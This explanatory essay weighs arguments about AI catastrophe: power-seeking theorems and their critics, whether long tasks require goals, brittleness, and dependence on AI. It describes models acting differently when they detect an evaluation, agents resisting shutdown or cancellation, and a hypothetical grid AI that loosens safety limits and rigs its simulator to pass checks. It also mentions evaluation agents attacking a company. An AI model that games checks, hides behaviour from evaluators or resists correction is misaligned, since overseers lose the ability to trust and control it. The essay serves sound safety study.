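No test can include every change in circumstances, and release is itself a change. Menon and his co-authors found transcripts in which a model recognised that it was being evaluated. If such a model behaves differently when it believes the situation is real, developers can make their tests more realistic, but they can't observe how it behaves in real use until they release it.

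## What follows for scenarios of catastrophe?

When an AI system fails in conditions its developers never tested, the harm depends on what it controls. A courier robot that breaks down on the ice delays one vial of medicine. Software that runs a power grid could misread its sensors in an ice storm and black out a country, even if it had no goals.

Most arguments about AI catastrophe concern an AI that takes control from people and keeps it. Such an AI would have to get past new obstacles, including people trying to stop it, while pursuing much the same goal throughout, though this needn't be the goal its designers intended. The robot that finds its way round a closed bridge and delivers the medicine to a garden centre is a harmless example of an agent that overcomes a new obstacle while pursuing an unintended goal.

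| Scenario | Does the system's ability have to carry over to new conditions? | Does the system have to keep pursuing one goal? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI takes control from people who oppose it | Yes | Yes, until nobody can stop it |
| An AI competently pursues a flawed objective | Yes, enough to find extreme ways of scoring well | Yes, until the harm is done |
| A brittle system fails while in charge of something dangerous | No | No |
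| People hand decisions to AI systems and can't take them back | Only in ordinary conditions | No |

More robust systems should have fewer accidents, but the same improvement removes one of the obstacles to a takeover.

### Three meanings of power

The usual argument for expecting a takeover starts from the claim that people will be able to build AIs that are smarter than they are and have goals, and will want to. Power helps with almost any goal, so these AIs will seek it at people's expense unless their makers prevent this or their goals happen to suit people. By default neither will be true, and the AIs will be very hard to stop. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, argue that this reasoning trades on an ambiguity in the word "power", which can mean any of three things:

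- Control of resources is the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, including other people's work. A president has a great deal of it. Control of one of Jupiter's moons wouldn't count, because our fate doesn't depend on it.
- Goal robustness is being well placed to achieve one particular goal, whatever happens.
- General usefulness is being well placed to achieve many different goals. It helps an observer who doesn't know what an agent wants to guess what the agent will try to get.

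Their example of goal robustness is two people travelling to an airport by bus, only one of whom has money for a taxi. If the bus gets there 80% of the time, and a taxi called after a breakdown arrives in time 90% of the time, the traveller with money catches the flight with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98, and the other with probability 0.8. The money gives the traveller power only because it allows a change of plan, so it would make no difference if the bus never broke down.

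Levinstein and Rushing expect a capable AI with a distant goal to seek goal robustness, because it can't foresee everything that might go wrong. Similarly, a chess player who can't yet see a checkmate tries to control the centre of the board, which helps against most replies. The courier robot is seeking power, in the sense of goal robustness, whenever it packs a spare battery. One exception is an agent that stakes everything on a fragile plan with a small chance of extreme success.

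They are much less sure that an AI would seek control of resources, because what makes a plan robust depends on the agent's goal and abilities. A mathematician who wants to prove theorems would cross the street for $10 million, but might not spend years getting rich. Someone who wants 100,000 followers on Twitter could become famous first, pay people to follow them, write scathing posts, or take over the world and force everyone to follow them. We would need to know a lot more about a clever agent to predict which of these it would choose. An AI that wants to calculate π might seize the world's chip factories, or it might decide that a healthy economy that keeps improving its chips is a more reliable source of computing power.

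An AI would find control of resources more attractive if people threatened its survival, or if it needed large amounts of a material that people also need. It might also kill people as a side effect, the way people kill animals when they develop land. Levinstein and Rushing put the chance that an advanced AI would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at 25%. This is a personal estimate, and they don't derive it from a calculation.

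Goal robustness and control of resources overlap when people could disrupt an agent's plan. A spare battery protects the robot's delivery against cold weather and takes nothing from anyone. But if the main risk is that the dispatcher will cancel the order, the obvious protection is to make sure the dispatcher can't. The danger from a robust agent therefore depends on how often people might obstruct it, and on whether it would accept a lower chance of success rather than prevent them from doing so.

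### Do long tasks require wanting something?

By 2023, some people were arguing that the fear of AI agents had been mistaken, because language models didn't seem to want anything. Soares (2023) replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that language models were also bad at long tasks, and that the two observations were more or less the same fact.

Soares argues that unexpected events keep disrupting long plans. A system that switched targets whenever it met an obstacle wouldn't reliably finish anything difficult. One that does finish must keep steering back to some target after each surprise, and this behaviour is all he means by "wanting". We wouldn't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

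Soares adds that the target may not be the one the developers trained the system for. For example, people's desires for food, warmth and admiration once led them to have many descendants, but people with those same desires later invented birth control. By the time developers discover that the target is wrong, they will have built something very good at getting past obstacles, including their attempt to shut it down.

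Some evidence links adaptability to success at long tasks. In preliminary results, *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* found a correlation of 0.95 between agents' scores on a simple adaptability test and on SWE-bench, a set of software-engineering tasks. But more capable models tend to do better at most things, so the correlation doesn't show that adaptability causes the success. It also gives little evidence about whether the models keep a goal of their own.

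The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised a different objection in the forum discussion of *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. A system that is good at working out which action would produce the most X might be equally good at working out which would produce the most Y. If its target comes from the prompt, people can change what it wants by changing the prompt. Arguments for catastrophe depend on a stronger kind of wanting, which people can't control or test.

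One reply in the discussion is that a system can't plan completely in advance for a complicated world, because it would have to prepare for every possible surprise. Something has to keep reasoning as events unfold. But the system still wouldn't need a lasting goal, because people could ask it for the next good action after each surprise. For example, developers could train an AI for a six-month project by having a person rate each hour of its work. The AI might then aim to take actions the person would approve of, rather than to complete the project by any means. This might make it less effective, but also less dangerous.

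Another participant thinks that a system that gets its target from its prompt still wants something, and that whether people can see and control the target is a separate question. Both sides still expect people to have less control if most of the system's skill comes from heavy reinforcement learning rather than from imitating people or from a framework that engineers wrote. Models already differ in how well instructions control them, since some of those running the simulated fund did not switch when researchers reversed their goal.

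Agency also comes in degrees. Levinstein and Rushing, following the AI researcher Richard Ngo, describe agents with goals as ones that plan, understand the effects of their decisions, choose by consequences, look beyond the immediate future, adapt their methods and keep fairly consistent desires. A system could be strong in some of these respects and weak in others. The courier robot might replan its route all morning without considering anything but routes. Suppose it has a 98% chance of delivering the medicine by normal means, and could raise this to 99% by taking over the ferry company. It would have a reason to do so if it cared only about maximising the chance of delivery, but not if its goal was to make deliveries in the ordinary way, even if it were just as good at getting round closed roads.

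So an agent can adapt very well without a goal that covers the whole world or the distant future. But developers have commercial reasons to build agents for larger and longer projects, and an agent's goals can grow as it understands more, just as some people now try to influence events on other continents. An agent with a smaller goal can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked the company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation was scored.

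A later review of Soares's post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* describes three ways a takeover might not follow even if he is right about long tasks. An AI could also want to act with integrity, and this desire could outweigh its desire to finish the task when the two conflicted. Developers might be able to give AIs a desire to finish tasks that doesn't make betrayal attractive in new situations. Or they could avoid building AIs that pursue long-term goals on their own, despite the economic pressure to build them.

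### Instrumental convergence and its critics

If agents with very different final goals would all pursue power, we could expect trouble from an AI without knowing its goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates this by quoting the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". It also warns that punishing an AI for seeking power might not help. Power often leads to results that trainers reward, so they could end up rewarding the AI for seeking power when nobody is watching.

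Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the thesis a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They define the power of a state $s$ as roughly how well an agent could do from there on average, across the goals it might have:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*$ is the most reward the agent can expect from that state onwards, with later rewards counting for less because $\gamma$ is below 1. $R(s)$ is the reward for the state itself, which the formula leaves out because power concerns the future. The fraction in front turns the total into a reward per step.

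Suppose an agent is in a hallway and has to enter one of several rooms and stay there forever. If the reward for each room is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the agent's power is the average value of the best room, which is $n/(n+1)$ for $n$ rooms. This is 0.5 for one room, 0.75 for three and 0.9 for nine. More options always help, but adding ninety rooms to the nine would only raise the agent's power from 0.9 to 0.99. Even when power is useful for every goal, gaining more of it isn't necessarily worth a large sacrifice.

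The theorems compare different ways of assigning the same rewards to states. Suppose a far-sighted agent can end up switched off or in one of three other permanent states. Being switched off ranks first in only six of the 24 possible rankings of these four outcomes, so in three-quarters of them the agent does better to avoid it. Turner and colleagues conjecture from their results that optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

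Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people tend to run together:

1. Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
2. Many different agents would probably pursue power.
3. Many different agents would probably pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The case for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but he argues that the leading arguments support only the weaker ones.

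The paper builds on *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), which criticizes several theorems. Thorstad objects that such theorems make almost no assumptions about the people who design the AI, although their choices will affect its goals. He also objects that the theorems model an AI as wise enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand or respond to reasons against doing so. The newer paper concentrates on Turner's theorems and adds a reply to informal arguments about misaligned goals.

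In one of Thorstad's objections, the designers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a set of nine harmless internal states, such as counting different sheep. An agent that enters can move between these states but never leave. With three outcomes outside Dreamland, a dream comes first in three-quarters of the possible rankings. By the earlier reasoning, most agents would choose to go in, and the designers would have a simple way to make them safe. If someone replies that a sensible agent would see that the dreams are much alike, then we can infer little from the number of states about what the agent will do. This also weakens the original argument that it would avoid being switched off.

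He also questions what we learn by swapping an agent's values. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would rob her if the numbers were swapped, but that doesn't mean this person nearly became a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of rankings in which a crime ranks first, but doesn't make the person any more likely to commit one. We can learn about real AIs by counting rankings only if training is about as likely to produce one ranking as another.

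Gallow's work on agents with random desires limits the thesis in another way. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that with few assumptions about the designers, agents tend to favour only keeping their present desires, preserving their options and leaving less to chance. An agent that disempowers people does not necessarily preserve its options, because it then has fewer others to interact with. Gallow also distinguishes keeping options open from making it as likely as possible that they stay open. An agent that prefers only the first has less reason to remove everyone who might one day interfere.

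In discussing informal arguments, Thorstad accepts that AIs will probably be misaligned to some degree. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't destroy humanity as a result. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or care so much about something else that it outweighed the harm. He doubts that training will go that badly wrong, partly because language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer quickly. When he then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it answered no and explained why.

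This is evidence that the model understood the moral problem. It is weaker evidence about what a trained agent would do under pressure, since an agent can describe a moral rule without following it. Thorstad's third claim is also stronger than some arguments for catastrophe require. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose argument is Thorstad's main example, claims only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power over people. A single dangerous agent could be enough if it succeeded, even if most others were harmless. But it would then have to overcome the harmless AIs as well as people, and instrumental convergence would no longer give us a reason to expect such an agent.

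*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that in many situations, an agent's options can't be ranked by power, so even an agent that values power may have no obvious way to get more of it. The courier robot, for example, might have to choose between a ferry pass and a spare battery, each of which helps with some deliveries and not others. The thesis then doesn't predict which it will choose. The paper argues that the thesis is more likely to be predictive if AIs have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. The most worrying predictions therefore depend on both an AI's goals and whether it ever gets such an opportunity.

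### When competence is the danger

An AI could also do great harm by pursuing an objective that its designers chose for good reasons. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an AI that maintains the software for a power grid. Its score depends on having few outages and passing regular safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. So the AI loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that its software still passes. These changes improve its score but increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

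The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but a more capable AI might find others. To study this, Marklund and colleagues make four main assumptions:

- The objective scores outcomes and ignores how the AI brought them about.
- The designers fix it before the AI learns about its environment.
- It only approximates what the designers want.
- The AI knows its environment well and chooses whatever policy gives the highest expected score.

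Marklund and colleagues also assume that acting at random is much safer than competently pursuing a random objective. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network will fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random score for its camera images would do all it could to get high-scoring images, and might rearrange the world to do so. The researchers choose a threshold between these two levels of performance and call anything below it catastrophic, so the word doesn't necessarily mean extinction.

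In their simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Let $s$ be the share of outcomes that are safe, $a$ the chance that the AI is able to bring about any given outcome, and $v$ the probability of a safe result that the designers insist on, where $v$ is greater than $s$. The objective must then contain at least this many bits of information about what the designers want:

$$\text{bits} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{a}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{s} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-s}\right]$$

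Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe. An AI whose objective contained no information about the designers' wishes would pick the outcome with the highest score, which would be safe only 1% of the time. Raising this to 50% takes about 2.3 bits of information if the designers know which outcomes are possible. But they don't know this in advance, so they have to provide good alternatives in case their first choices are impossible. If any given outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits.

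That is only about 0.3 megabytes, less than many photographs. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are far rarer or any particular outcome is far harder to bring about. Marklund and colleagues expect this in practice, because an outcome for the grid's software is a record of everything that happens to it. They suggest that specifying one such outcome might take terabytes and that a good set of alternatives might contain millions or billions.

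The main theorem of Marklund and colleagues assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This is a strong assumption, because someone who knows that a blackout in one city is bad can infer that a blackout in the next city is bad too. They extend the result to groups of outcomes with the same value, but still assume that the value of one group reveals nothing about the value of another. They argue that the requirement would stay large if outcomes within a group tended to be possible or impossible together. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work, so it is not yet known how large the requirement is for real systems.

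They also prove a result about agents that don't pursue their objective so hard. Such an agent chooses among policies with probabilities $P$ that maximise

$$\lambda \times \text{expected score} - D(P \,\|\, P_0)$$

where $P_0$ is a safe, uninformed way of choosing and $D$ measures how far $P$ departs from it. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, the agent behaves almost as it would without the objective, and when $\lambda$ is very large, it puts almost everything into its score. For any limit on information, however strict, there is some objective within the limit and some value of $\lambda$ for which the agent does better than the uninformed baseline, provided that some of the uninformed policies are in fact better than others. This shows that a limited agent can be useful, but it doesn't tell designers how to find the right limit.

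The theory doesn't cover cases where the designer keeps correcting the objective while the AI works. For example, a hospital dispatcher who can tell a courier robot where patients have moved doesn't need to anticipate a merger when writing the original order. Marklund and colleagues recommend studying this approach, which would work only if the AI accepted the corrections. Many current AI systems have frozen parameters and may not be pursuing an explicit objective when people use them. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether their result applies to such systems.

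### Does brittleness protect people?

If competence can make an AI dangerous, an AI that breaks down easily may be safer in some respects. Suppose a takeover would require an AI to get past 20 unfamiliar obstacles, and it has a 90% chance at each. Its chance of getting past all of them is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

If the agent can recover from nine out of ten of its failures, its chance of passing each obstacle rises to 99%, and its overall chance rises to 82%. A fairly modest improvement in recovery can therefore remove most of the protection the obstacles provide. Games in which nobody tries to stop the player are a poor guide to the chances of a takeover, but the recent gains on ARC-AGI-3 make it unwise to assume that AI agents will always get stuck.

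The calculation also assumes a single attempt. With ten independent attempts at 12% each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 73%. But people might notice the first failure and prevent the rest. This may be the best protection that brittleness offers, because an AI that fails often is likely to reveal its intentions before it can carry them out. People would still have to recognise the warning and act on it, and some failures may look like ordinary software faults.

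An agent that drifts from its goal every few hours may never complete a takeover plan that takes months. But several agents could each do part of the work, or one could cause serious harm before its goal changed. Drift could also lead an agent with a harmless goal to adopt a harmful one.

Developers aren't trying to preserve these weaknesses. According to the review under *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, an AI that doesn't work hard towards long-term goals is reassuring if you're worried about catastrophe, but disappointing if you want it to run a company. Customers who want an AI to run a company will pay to have the weakness fixed.

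Brittleness also makes accidents more likely. Suppose the software for a power grid meets 1,000 dangerous situations a year and handles each correctly with probability 0.999. If its failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

Designers could try to get the benefit without the accidents by making the system stop and ask for help when conditions become unfamiliar. This works for a courier robot, which can wait safely at the side of the road. It is less useful for a power grid, where stopping could cause a blackout.

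### Catastrophe without agency

An accident of this kind can become a catastrophe if many places depend on the same system. Suppose ten cities each have a 1% chance that their grid software will fail in a severe storm. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in $10^{20}$. If every city uses the same software and it fails in the same conditions everywhere, that chance is 1%, even though each city's software is as reliable as before.

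Broken software, however, won't try to stop engineers from replacing it, as an AI that wanted to keep control might. The damage would be permanent only if it happened very quickly or destroyed what people need for the repair. An automated weapons system that mistook a flock of birds for an attack could meet the first condition, even if it shut down a minute later.

People could also give AI systems power that the systems never sought. A system that trades stocks successfully may end up controlling a large part of an economy without representing power as a goal, or even having a concept of an economy. Similarly, humans came to dominate other species without a centuries-long plan, as many people made slightly better tools or explored a little further and the effects accumulated.

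A city might replace its human couriers with robots, then close the training school for couriers and sell the vans. Each decision could save money and make sense at the time. The robots wouldn't need to resist being switched off, because the city would already depend on them too much to do it. If the robots then failed in unusual weather, the city would have no other way to deliver medicine.

These scenarios don't require an AI that pursues power, so Thorstad's objections to instrumental convergence don't apply to them. Making the AI's goal safer wouldn't prevent them. The city would protect itself better by keeping some vans and drivers and using them often enough to know they still work.
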